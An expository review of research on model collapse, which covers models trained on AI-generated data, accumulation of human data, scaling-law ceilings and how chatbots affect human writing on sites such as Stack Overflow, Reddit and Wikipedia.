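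This experiment combined several sources of error, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The model was small. The team generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so favours predictable text. The team also discarded all the human text after the first round. When they kept a random 10% of it, the model got only slightly worse.

### Early experiments with images

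The two kinds of damage, lower quality and lower variety, are easier to see in image models. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on photographs of faces, then trained each new version only on the previous version's pictures. A faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each new version, and the pictures became less realistic and less varied.

The team then changed the generation setting λ to 0.7, which favours typical faces. The pictures stayed realistic but lost variety faster. Another type of generator showed the same pattern with handwritten digits, which were illegible by the tenth generation without a bias towards typical examples but stayed legible with one, though they increasingly resembled a single version of each numeral. Keeping the best-looking output therefore hid the loss of variety from anyone who judged the pictures one at a time.

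Another face experiment kept the original photographs alongside the generated ones. The models' error, measured as the distance between generated and real images, grew more slowly. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image generators on their own output, starting from up to 32,768 small photographs. Early generations produced new images, but later ones increasingly copied pictures from their training sets. The generated images gathered into many tight clusters while their overall range stayed fairly stable, so variance does not capture this kind of damage.

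Variance was therefore a poor predictor of copying. Entropy, which falls when images bunch together, predicted it well: the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of a novelty score. Larger datasets delayed the shift to copying. With 1,024 images, the first model was already copying. The bell-curve example suggests a decline over about *n* rounds, but these generators lost their originality within a few, so the slow theoretical rates may not hold for complex models.

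### When more data stops helping

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. A change in these laws is closer to the idea of a ceiling than a drop in quality is. Dohmatob and colleagues asked what happens to scaling laws when a model is trained on another model's output.

An idealised learner memorises every item it sees and fails on every item it has not seen. The *i*th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/*i*ᵝ, which is close to how words are distributed in real text. With β = 1.5, the error after *T* samples of human data is roughly 1/∛*T*. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, but the error keeps falling as long as more data arrive.

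Now suppose that the data come from a model that produces only the *r* most common items. The error becomes

*E* ≈ 1/∛*T* + 1/√*r*.

More samples shrink the first term but not the second. If *r* is 1,000, the second term is about 3.2%. Beyond roughly 32,000 samples, the second term is larger than the first, and more data makes little difference. With a million samples, the error would be about 1% on human data and 4.2% on the model's output. If generation thins the tail but doesn't cut it off, the error keeps falling as samples are added, but more slowly.

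Even an unbiased model imposes a limit of this kind, because its training data lacked some of the rare items. If it was trained on *T*₀ samples, a second model trained on *T* samples of its output has an error of about 1/∛*T* + 1/∛*T*₀. More output reduces only the first term, so even unlimited output cannot teach the second model the items missing from the first model's data.

Dohmatob and colleagues add another 1/∛*T*₀ to the damage for each generation, so it grows in proportion to the number of generations. That is probably too pessimistic for sampling error. For the same learner, the survival formula from Suresh and colleagues gives about 1.7 times as much damage after eight generations as after one, rather than eight times as much. This is because items that survive the early generations have often become more common and are harder to lose.

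The team tested the theory by training a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. High divisors form the tail of the data because they are rare. A divisor of 10 comes up a hundred times less often than a divisor of 1. The model learned new divisors in sudden bursts during training. A second model, trained only on the first one's answers, lost part of the tail and failed to learn some of the divisors that a model trained on correct data learned.

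The team also fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages. For each later generation, the previous model received the first 96 tokens of every passage and wrote the last 32. Training on the first set of generated endings still helped, though less than training on the originals, and the second set was much less useful. The decline therefore also occurred in a model more than fifty times the size of OPT-125M. But both generation settings, top-*p* sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, made unlikely tokens rarer, so the result doesn't show what happens with unbiased output.

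### Eight meanings of model collapse

Researchers disagree about whether results like these count as collapse, partly because they define the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three families: those based on a model's average error on real data, on the distribution of its outputs, and on how much it benefits from more data. Collapse would amount to an intelligence ceiling under only some of the eight.

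| Family | Model collapse means that … | Would it be a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real data | error rises catastrophically | Yes, if it affected every new model |
| Error on real data | error rises at all | No |
| Error on real data | error grows without limit over the generations | Eventually |
| Shape of the output | variety shrinks towards zero | Eventually |
| Shape of the output | whole groups of data disappear or blur together | In the areas affected |
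| Shape of the output | the tail disappears | For rare knowledge and skills |
| Shape of the output | models produce things that real data would never contain | Not by itself |
| Value of more data | the scaling law changes | Yes, if error stops falling |

Whether the models collapsed in Alemohammad's face experiment with the original photographs depends on the definition of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues saw the error double and concluded that keeping the photographs only delays the decline. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the error level off in the same graph and concluded that the models had avoided collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the first team counted any rise in error as collapse, while the second counted only a rise without limit.

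A single paper can also use more than one definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of the original distribution's tails and, later, of resemblance to the original. But they also prove that the expected distance between the fitted bell curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the mean drifting, not from the variance shrinking toward zero. In the OPT experiment, perplexity levelled off over the generations tested instead of growing without limit. Shumailov and colleagues still called the result collapse, in part because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced.

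Schaeffer and colleagues also hold that the OPT models did not lose the tail, but this is debatable. Later generations produced more text that was probable under the first model, as they would if the tail were thinning, though they also produced some very improbable text. Average perplexity cannot show whether the tail was lost, because rare items contribute little to it.

Defining model collapse as any rise in error is too weak for the ceiling argument, because better algorithms can outweigh a small rise. If every new model were catastrophically damaged, progress would stop at the last good one. Progress would also stop eventually if error grew without limit or models lost all variety, but if sampling error were the only cause, that could take many thousands of generations.

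Losing rare information would produce an uneven ceiling. Models could keep improving at common tasks while their knowledge of rare diseases or little-used programming languages stayed the same or declined.

The definition that best fits the argument is a scaling law that flattens out, because beyond that point more text of the same kind no longer helps. This limits only what a developer can gain from that kind of text. It becomes a ceiling on capability if no other source supplies the missing material and AI progress depends on that material (premises 4 and 5 of the argument).

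Schaeffer and colleagues weighted the studies by how closely they match the way developers train models. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They expect models to lose part of the tail of the data distribution, though they cannot say how much or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. Their optimism about average error depends on human text staying in the training data as AI text accumulates.

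## Does the damage continue when human data are kept?

Developers rarely discard old text when they collect more from the web. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) compared published accounts of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found signs that developers reuse much of the earlier data and add newer web text. Researchers call this accumulation. The human text remains after twenty rounds, but its share of the total keeps shrinking.

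### The same experiment with and without the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement and accumulation. The team pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. Under replacement, the next model was trained from scratch on only the newest collection. Under accumulation, it was trained on the original stories and everything earlier models had generated.

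Under replacement, the loss on original stories rose from round to round for every model size. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing phrases like "Grandma's possibilitant". Under accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell.

The accumulating models also had more text to learn from, which might have explained their advantage. To test this, the team trained each model only on generated stories, but on as many as accumulation would have supplied. Loss rose more slowly but still rose, so the extra text did not fully explain the advantage. Keeping the original stories also made a difference.

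However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories. The experiment shows that a fixed reference corpus protects later models, whether or not humans wrote it. It's also an easy test, because stories for small children contain few rare facts for later models to lose.

The team repeated the comparison with other kinds of data. A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules held roughly steady for eight rounds under accumulation. The error of an image model trained on photographs of celebrities kept rising under accumulation, although much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in broad respects such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. So a model can lose part of the tail even while the original photographs remain in its training set. In work by Gonzalo Martínez and others, a different image model with far less data deteriorated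 quickly despite accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note this discrepancy but could not explain it.

### Why the error levels off

A simple linear model shows what accumulation does to the errors. Each data point has *d* input numbers and one output, a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real points. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those.

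The first model's expected squared error, not counting the noise in the outputs themselves, is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). Under replacement, each round adds the same amount again, so the error after *n* rounds is

*n* · σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

Under accumulation, the batch that arrives in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool. Its noise therefore shifts the estimate by only 1/*i* as much, and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that the total is

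σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

Suppose there are 100 inputs and 1,101 real data points. Then *T* − *d* − 1 is 1,000, and the first model's error is 0.1σ². After 20 rounds, the choice of training data makes a large difference:

| Training data in round 20 | Data points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest generated batch (replacement) | 1,101 | 2.0σ² |
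| Only output of the previous model, in growing amounts | 22,020 | 0.36σ² |
| The real points and all generated batches (accumulation) | 22,020 | 0.16σ² |
| Only the original real points | 1,101 | 0.10σ² |
| Only real points | 22,020 | 0.005σ² |

When models train only on generated data, in growing amounts, the error rises slowly but without limit, as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The error also rises without limit in the bell-curve example from Xu and colleagues if the corpus grows by a fixed amount each round.

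Under accumulation, the error stays below 0.165σ² however many rounds follow. But the original data alone gave an error of 0.10σ², so the model would have done better without any of the 20,919 generated points. A developer who had collected the same number of points from the real world would have an error about 35 times smaller.

The main weakness of accumulation as a reply to the ceiling argument is that a bound on the error rules out steady decline but not a plateau. In the linear model, the error does plateau, because only more real data can bring it below its starting level. The language models did slightly better, with their loss sometimes falling under accumulation, possibly because they took more training steps as the pool grew.

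In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) examined how far the favourable result for linear models extends to other models. They analysed maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, as pretraining also aims to do. Their main condition is that these probabilities change smoothly with the parameters. When their conditions hold and earlier data are kept, the model stays close to the true distribution even as the human share of the pool approaches zero. The number of samples per round must grow, but only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

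Barzilai and Shamir also constructed cases in which accumulation fails. In one, the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being bad, even though all the original data are still in the pool. In another, collapse always happens eventually, and larger samples barely delay it. Both kinds of model learn well from real data. These cases are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their smoothness conditions, at least approximately. The cases therefore disprove the claim that keeping the old data always prevents collapse, but they give little reason to expect collapse in language models.

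### A fixed budget and a fixed share of AI text

Accumulating data takes more computing power each round. In round 20 the model trains on twenty times as much data as in round 1, so a developer whose computing budget does not grow has to train on a sample of the pool. A random sample of 1,101 points would contain only about 55 real points.

Vu and colleagues consider sampling from an accumulated pool the most realistic description of current practice. In their version, the developer reserves a fixed share of every training set for the original data. They show that for linear models, under some conditions on the inputs, the error then settles at a finite level. If nothing is reserved, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does under replacement.

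A limited budget is therefore a serious problem only for a developer who samples indiscriminately. A developer with an archive from before 2022 can give it as much weight as they like. But a corpus that relies on the archive will match current writing less well each year, as the experiments by Thomas and colleagues on older and newer text suggest.

Barzilai and Shamir cite *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Elvis Dohmatob and others, for the finding that even a small amount of synthetic data can make a model significantly worse. That paper concerns a single round of training, in which some of the data come from a linear model that differs from the truth.

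A simplified version shows why collecting more data may not help. Suppose a share *p* of the training data comes from a faulty model whose squared error is *E*, and the inputs are otherwise alike. With unlimited data, the new model ends up at a weighted average of the truth and the faulty model, so its own squared error is

*p*² · *E*.

If 10% of the data are synthetic, the new model inherits 1% of the faulty model's error. At 35%, it inherits about 12%. Adding more data in the same proportions cannot reduce this inherited error, so the new model's error stops falling as the corpus grows. This change in the scaling law is the kind of collapse that comes closest to an intelligence ceiling.

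How much this matters depends on *E*. In the accumulation experiments, each model learned from mostly the same data as its successor and made fairly small errors, so the successor had little error to inherit. If developers improve their models, the text those models put on the web will contain smaller errors, and the limit will move. Halving the share of AI text reduces the inherited error by three quarters. If the text comes from several models with different errors, some of the errors cancel out. The objection is strongest where all models make the same mistake and nobody corrects it before posting.

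*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the share of AI text that a model can safely train on has an upper limit, which depends on the task.

### How much outside data each round needs

Suppose that a developer does add real data in every round, but less and less of it. Zenil and colleagues calculated whether the model still recovers from an initial error. Call the true distribution *P* and the model in round *s* *Q*ₛ, and let αₛ be the weight of outside data in that round. The next model learns the mixture

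*Q*ₛ₊₁ = αₛ*P* + (1 − αₛ)*Q*ₛ.

Subtracting *P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the gap between model and truth by 1 − αₛ. Counting rounds from 0, the fraction of the initial error left after *t* rounds is

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

If no weight is exactly 1, this product shrinks to zero only when the weights add up to infinity. The outside share can itself approach zero, as long as it does so slowly enough.

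| Weight of outside data | Initial error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every round | 35% | 0.003% | None |
| 1/(*s* + 2), or 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 9% | 1% | None |
| 1/(*s* + 2)², or 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | 55% | 50.5% | Half |

The sum of the weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows slowly but without limit. The weights 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, so half of the initial error is permanent.

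The shares 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are also the human shares of an accumulating pool to which each model adds as much text as there was at the start. But such a pool would not get rid of the error. If it holds equal amounts of human text and text from a flawed model, the next model learns the average of the two and has half the flaw. Its output has the same composition as the pool, so adding that output, or any later batch, changes nothing. Keeping the human text halves the flaw, but the other half remains permanently because the old AI text is kept too. In the calculation by Zenil and colleagues, the flaw fades because every round drops the older AI text and brings in real data again.

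This calculation's biggest omission is sampling noise, because it assumes each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly, whereas a real model learns from a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues treat this noise separately and prove that the total error vanishes if the outside weights add up to infinity and the average number of outside items per round also grows without limit.

A fixed sample size does not meet that second condition when the weights shrink. With 1,000 samples per round and weights of 1/(*s* + 2), the average number of outside items falls below one after about a thousand rounds. Samples that grow as (*s* + 2)² would be enough. The calculation also leaves out biased generation settings and imperfect learning, and it treats the truth as fixed while the real world changes. But it could understate how much correction a model gets, because it counts only outside data. Zenil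 and colleagues stress that an experiment or a proof checker can correct a model without taking up any share of the training set.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) accounts for the errors that each new round of training introduces. Diffusion models generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. If every training set contains a fixed share α of fresh real data, an error's contribution shrinks to (1 − α)²ᵐ of its original size after *m* rounds. With 10% fresh data, it halves about every three rounds.

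Each round still adds new errors, though. If the amount added is always the same, the total settles at about 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that amount, apart from constant factors, where α is the share of fresh data. That is 5.3 times one round's error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the gap to the real data cannot close as long as the new errors stay above some minimum size.

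They tested this on artificial data with ten dimensions and several clusters. After 20 rounds, the output of models trained with 10% fresh data had scattered widely. With 50%, the clusters had spread but were still recognisable, and with 90% they were stable. Yet when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the human text in their OPT experiment, the model got only slightly worse, so the share that is enough differs between experiments.

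### Can a single data point prevent collapse?

King's College London's May 2026 press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* announced a much smaller requirement, saying that as little as one data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases". Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* also describes a remedy that needs only one human-made data point.

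The research behind these reports appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. An earlier version, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), deals with exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls per hour. The paper makes a weaker claim than the press release, saying that one outside point in each round of retraining "may" prevent collapse, depending on the model. A developer would also need a new point every round.

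Without outside data, a Poisson model eventually produces only zeros, much as the bell curve eventually loses all its variance. One real observation per round is enough for the model to recover, and it then fluctuates around the true value instead of getting stuck at zero. In this paper, "preventing collapse" means only that the model keeps fluctuating in this way, not that it is accurate.

Suppose the data follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and each round combines *m* real observations with a very large number of generated ones. Jangjoo and colleagues derive the long-run distribution of the model's mean, which has variance μ/(2*m*). A direct estimate from *k* real observations has variance μ/*k*. One real observation per round therefore makes the model about as accurate as an estimate from two real observations, even if every round also includes a million generated ones. If the true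 mean is 10, the model is typically off by about 2.2, while a direct estimate from a million real observations is typically off by about 0.003.

So a small amount of real data can save a model from total collapse but still leave it very inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues also warn that their analysis assumes classical statistics, while large neural networks operate in a very different regime. King's College London mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger models. The press reports are therefore weak evidence that one human data point could protect a chatbot.

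### Many models learning from one another

These calculations all follow one line of models, but the web contains text from many. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. In their analysis, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a group of models that has no connection to a stable source, which is either natural data or a model that nobody retrains. They define collapse as error that grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

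This means that a model can train entirely on AI text without collapsing, provided the text comes from models that are connected to stable sources and not to a closed group. It also means that a model trained mostly on natural data can collapse if the rest comes from a closed group, such as three models that learn only from each other. In linear regression, the closed group's error grows without limit, so the error of a model that takes even a small fixed share of its data from the group eventually does too.

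One new arrow can cause this. In another of their examples, an old model that nobody updates serves as a stable source for four others. Its developer then starts retraining it on the output of one of the four, and those two become a closed group. All five collapse, even though one of them also receives natural data.

The result applies to an unlimited number of rounds in which every arrow keeps carrying at least a fixed share of the data. For it to apply to chatbots, some developers would have to stop using human text, and others would have to keep training on their models' output as it got worse. That seems unlikely among the large developers, who still use human archives. It is more plausible for small models repeatedly fine-tuned on each other's answers.

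Training on other models' answers can also help. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 350-million-parameter OPT model, one on general science questions, one on school mathematics and one on school science. The models then trained for 15 rounds on a mixture of human data and a shared pool of their own answers. When half of the data came from the pool, the models improved on subjects they had not originally been fine-tuned on. In one case, a model's loss on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model that had been fine-tuned on that subject.

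The improvement came from human data that one developer had and the others lacked. The generated answers passed on some of the knowledge in that data, but that knowledge was limited, and the models performed more and more alike. Other companies' AI text on the web may therefore help a developer at first, especially if those companies own private data, but it cannot supply anything that none of the companies has.

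Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether one model or several is better. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia articles among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and fine-tuned each copy on its own part. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the output and divided it equally among the copies again. Only the first round used human text.

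The single model did best at first, because it had seen all the articles, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity. The 16 models started badly, with only about 50,000 tokens each, and then improved. The longer the experiment ran, the more models it took to get the best average result. In a larger version with 350-million-parameter models, the single model collapsed more severely and the advantage of diversity grew. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original articles in each round also helped, but Hodel and West found that the number of models mattered more.

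The copies differed because each had learned from separate articles. Commercial models have much less of this diversity. Vu and colleagues point out that the training sets of well-known models overlap heavily, often including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books. Having ten competing chatbots may therefore protect against collapse much less than having ten models trained on separate sources.

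## Does AI reduce the supply of new human writing and ideas?

Fresh human data is the most reliable protection against model collapse, but AI may reduce how much of it people produce. A programmer who once asked a question on a public forum can now ask a chatbot, and then nobody posts the question or the answer where a later model could learn from it. Because this effect comes from changes in people's habits, it could occur even if crawlers collected no AI text.

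### The fall of Stack Overflow

The clearest case is Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

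The number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT, by about 8% a year from 2016 to 2022. Three more years at that rate would have left about 1.05 million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual figure. The site's reputation for hostile moderation, which PPC Land mentions as another cause, is years older than ChatGPT. AI is the obvious explanation for the sudden acceleration, though some of its effect was probably indirect, since people have less reason to ask questions on a forum once others start leaving.

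*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes. Two were programming forums, one Russian and one Chinese, and ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was still poor at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower relative to these sites. The average reduction over the six months was 15%.

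The team considers 25% a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. But the estimate would also include any unrelated change that affected only Stack Overflow.

ChatGPT replaced good questions as well as bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that beginners and experts both posted less, and that the votes posts received changed little. Over a longer period, however, easy questions declined faster. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

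Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but they measure the share of questions that are advanced, and the total number of questions was collapsing. If advanced questions made up the same share of the whole site as of its Python questions, their number fell from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

An early increase in original questions didn't last either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions up to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Those figures imply a base of about 43,000 such questions a month, but in December 2025 the site received only 3,314 questions of any kind.

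A model can still learn from the old archive of roughly 24 million questions as well as before, but the archive has nearly stopped growing. Questions from the first seven months of 2026 added about 0.05% to it, so a model will learn very little from them about software released that year. Developers would have to get that knowledge from documentation, code or their own tests.

### Reddit and Wikipedia

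Stack Overflow is not typical of the web. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit advice communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 Reddit hobby communities over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

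They also repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. Communities for idle curiosity, such as "explain like I'm five", lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby groups after the launch, but they had been losing about 18% a year long before it. Without the earlier dates, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that ChatGPT reduced posting.

Steady totals could still hide a decline in human posts if AI posts replaced the missing ones. Ibrahim and Zaki's detectors suggest that the share of posts written by AI rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. That gap would need to be about 5 points to hide a fall of 8.3%, the smallest that earlier researchers reported for Reddit. The upper end of Ibrahim and Zaki's least favourable estimate is 6.5 points, so they cannot quite rule out a hidden fall of that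 size. Their main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. In 2024 and 2025, advice communities had 24% more posts than the hobby communities' trend implied, but by then Google had licensed Reddit's content and changed its search results, so the increase is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect.

Ibrahim and Zaki note that *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. Stack Overflow's decline therefore can't be explained by its focus on programming alone. People may go to Reddit partly for social contact.

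Wikipedia has lost readers, but it is much less clear that it has lost writers. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation attributes the drop to AI and AI search summaries. A 2026 article in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, cites a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025 but says AI is probably not the main cause. It attributes the fall to a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of searching for articles.

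More targeted comparisons find smaller effects. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%; Google disputes the metric. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, especially new ones, but that result was inconclusive. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) also describes the effects on editing as muted.

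Wikipedia could still lose editors as it loses readers, only more slowly. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

### Writing that crawlers cannot reach

People may keep writing on sites that no longer let AI developers copy their pages for free. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had used its content for training without permission. According to PPC Land, Reddit has earned $36 million in one quarter from licensing its data. Stack Overflow has much less bargaining power because its users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence, though Han and colleagues note that it signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024.

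Website owners have a motive for such restrictions. Pew counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by bots and crawlers in 2025, and they don't edit articles or donate.

Restrictions on crawlers don't reduce the amount of human writing, but they can raise the AI share of a public crawl. Suppose AI text is on 24% of pages, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for August 2026, and sites with a quarter of the human pages block crawlers. The AI share of the remaining crawl would rise to about 30% with no new AI pages. Large companies could pay for access to the blocked sites, so the restrictions would mainly hurt open projects and small developers.

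### A model of knowledge collapse

People's incentives determine whether a decline in public learning stops or causes further decline. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models these incentives mathematically. In the model, each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own situation, such as one patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the situation is assumed to be worthless without general knowledge.

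Learning takes effort, and the learner makes all of it. That effort improves their own decision and also adds a little to what the community knows. Everyone who comes later benefits from that addition, but the learner gets almost nothing for it and so ignores it when deciding how hard to work. AI gives people useful advice about their own situations, which removes their main reason for making the effort.

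Let *X*ₜ be the precision of the community's general knowledge in period *t*, meaning one divided by the variance of its best estimate. New learning adds *K*ₜ, which is proportional to the effort per person and the size of the community. The world also changes by a random amount with variance Σ² each period, which makes old knowledge less accurate. The next generation inherits

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [1/(*X*ₜ + *K*ₜ) + Σ²].

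The stock therefore shrinks whenever new learning is less than

Σ²*X*ₜ² / (1 − Σ²*X*ₜ).

With Σ² = 0.1 and a stock of 5, the community must add 5 each period to keep the stock at 5. If AI reduces the addition to 3, the stock falls to 4.4 in the next period, and if effort then stayed constant, it would eventually settle at about 4.2. But people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own situation, so they study less, and the stock falls further.

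How far it falls depends on how strongly people respond. In the model, total collapse can become self-sustaining only if the elasticity of effort exceeds 4, meaning that a 10% lower reward makes people cut their effort by more than a third. The threshold is 4 because, when little knowledge remains, the effort needed to maintain the stock *X* is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock reduces the required effort to a quarter but the chosen effort to an eighth, so the community can't rebuild the stock.

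Above that threshold, a community with enough general knowledge can still sustain it if AI is only moderately accurate, but if AI is accurate enough, every community ends up with none. Below the threshold, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it. In either case, larger communities that share what they learn keep more of it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity and that it probably varies a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, whereas someone fixing a spreadsheet may be happy to stop learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for having each generation disappear after one period, leaving no older people to pass on what they know.

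A bigger gap for the ceiling argument is that the model holds AI's accuracy fixed, so AI advice stays just as accurate after human knowledge has collapsed, even though people can't use it. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI systems need human knowledge as an input, but their equations don't include that dependence. If AI did get worse as human knowledge shrank, people would have more reason to learn for themselves, which could slow or stop the decline.

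Vincent, Thebault-Spieker and Desprez, in *Tipping Points for Content Ecosystems*, explicitly connect the supply of human writing to AI capability. They imagine a site where one visitor in a hundred contributes and one contribution in a hundred is excellent, so each excellent document takes 10,000 visits. If AI halves both the number of visits and the share of visitors who contribute, the site produces a quarter as many excellent documents. They suggest that AI in 2030 could then be weaker than in 2024. That goes too far, because developers would still have the documents from before 2024. With fewer new documents, the archive would grow more slowly and parts of it would go out of date. This could slow AI progress in some fields but would not by itself reverse it.

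### Do people who use AI write more alike?

People can write as much as before and still contribute fewer ideas if they all rely on the same tool. In an experiment by Kosmyna and others, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, people who used ChatGPT wrote essays that were much more similar to one another. Kallel and El Louadi caution that this was a small laboratory study, and they doubt how far its results extend to ordinary work.

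*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that generative AI enhanced individual creativity but reduced the collective diversity of new content. If a chatbot gives a hundred writers the same good idea, most of them may write something better than they would have alone, but their work as a whole will contain fewer ideas.

A small amount of similarity can be costly when people pool what they know. Suppose *n* people each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ because they consulted the same chatbot. Their average is only as accurate as that of

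*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent people. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand people are worth about 20, and recruiting more would hardly help. The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it can't be read as a measure of how much an essay is worth as training data, but it shows why counting pages may overstate the supply of human knowledge.

Specialised tools might limit the damage. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents another theoretical model, in which replacing several AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data with a single global one worsens what people learn about at least one subject.

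### What could make up for the missing writing

Some of the missing writing may have moved to private places. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a fall in public questions doesn't show whether people have stopped reasoning through problems or now do it in private chats and company wikis. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that conversations with a chatbot belong to the company that runs it. OpenAI could therefore gain records while the public web loses them, and a company with few users would lose the public records without gaining many private ones.

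AI can also help people publish things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A doctor might use it to turn a difficult case into a report, or a programmer to turn a quick fix into proper documentation. In the model of knowledge collapse, if AI halves people's effort but doubles what each hour adds to public knowledge, the stock of public knowledge doesn't shrink. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which AI made people faster at writing and customer support. Those studies measured private productivity, though, and none shows that people used the saved time to write for the public.

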